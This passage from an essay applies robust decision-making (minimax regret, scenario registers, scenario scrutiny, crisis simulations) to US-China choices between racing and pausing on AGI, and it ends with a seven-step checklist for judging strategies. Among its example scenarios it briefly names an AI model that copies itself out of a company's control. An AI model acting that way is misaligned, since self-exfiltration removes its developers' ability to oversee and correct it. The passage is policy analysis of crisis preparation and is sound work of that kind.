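Each repair has drawbacks, and those of the last version would be unnecessary if breakouts were slow and monitors reliable. But no single estimate of China's intentions would have revealed both weaknesses, because one hurts the United States when China is willing to cooperate and the other when China defects.

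Some objections to regret still apply to this method. Lempert and colleagues measure a strategy against the others on their list, so it can look good because the others are poor. They also acknowledge that minimax regret can give too much weight to unlikely disasters, and that people in a group can manipulate it by lying about how seriously they take each future. They respond by showing everyone where a strategy fails and letting them argue about whether that future is believable. This helps only if the group includes people who want to find the failures.

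### Applications to AI

Most work applying these ideas to AI policy has adopted the way of thinking but not the large computer searches. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that planning around a forecast leads to gridlock if people disagree about the forecast and to overconfidence if they agree. People who disagree about probabilities can still tell each other what they would do if particular events happened.

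Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a register of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

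The proposal is for the organisations that would have to respond to an AI crisis, and two rival governments would be much less willing to share their plans. A defector with a full list of American triggers would know how far it could go. But part of the reasoning still applies to rivals. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate policy in which players had to contribute enough money to avert a disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who preferred to cooperate. Washington and Beijing don't know what level of AI capability is dangerous either, so an agreed warning sign might help them even if it were somewhat arbitrary.

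The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends a simpler test, in which a policy's supporter writes a plausible story where the policy makes the world better. The test's advocates think many proposals for handling AGI fail it. Writing the story forces the supporter to say who acts, in what order and with what information. The test doesn't replace a wide search of possible futures, though, because a skilled writer can usually find one in which a favourite plan works.

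In a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, Girven describes another approach, a simulation platform called Infinite Potential on which officials and others rehearse their responses to AI crises. Human players can react in ways that no modeller thought to include, such as with panic or wounded pride. But each exercise covers only a few futures, and the players' choices depend on who takes part.

A government could combine these methods, using stories and exercises to discover what might happen and a model to find out which of those possibilities would change its decision.

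### Judging a proposed strategy

A reader faced with a plan for racing, pausing or something in between can apply much of this without a computer.

1. **Ask how the rival would respond.** Consider a China that would match American restraint and American racing, one that would race regardless, and one that would cheat a partner but back down from a stronger opponent. A plan's supporters often have only one of these in mind.
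2. **Compare the plan with real alternatives.** Include at least one that lets the government check on China and change course. Leave out options that nobody would choose, since they can distort the comparison.
3. **Work out the break-even trust.** If every reasonable estimate of China's willingness falls on the same side of it, further argument about China's intentions won't change the decision.
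4. **Look for the future in which the plan does worst.** Vary the danger of haste, the speed of breakout, the chance of detection and the rate of false alarms, and include accidents that nobody intended.
5. **Repair the plan and search again.** Count the cost of each repair, and stop when the remaining failures seem less worrying than the next repair's price.
6. **Find out what the government could still undo.** A plan should name the events that would make it change course, the people who would decide and the time they would need. A failure that leaves no chance to respond deserves more weight than a larger loss that the government could recover from.
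7. **State what a person would have to believe to reject the plan.** At a *C* of 3, with a 70% chance of catching a cheater in time, few false alarms and a willing China that would answer racing with racing, racing beats the monitored pause only for someone who thinks China is less than about 14% likely to be willing.
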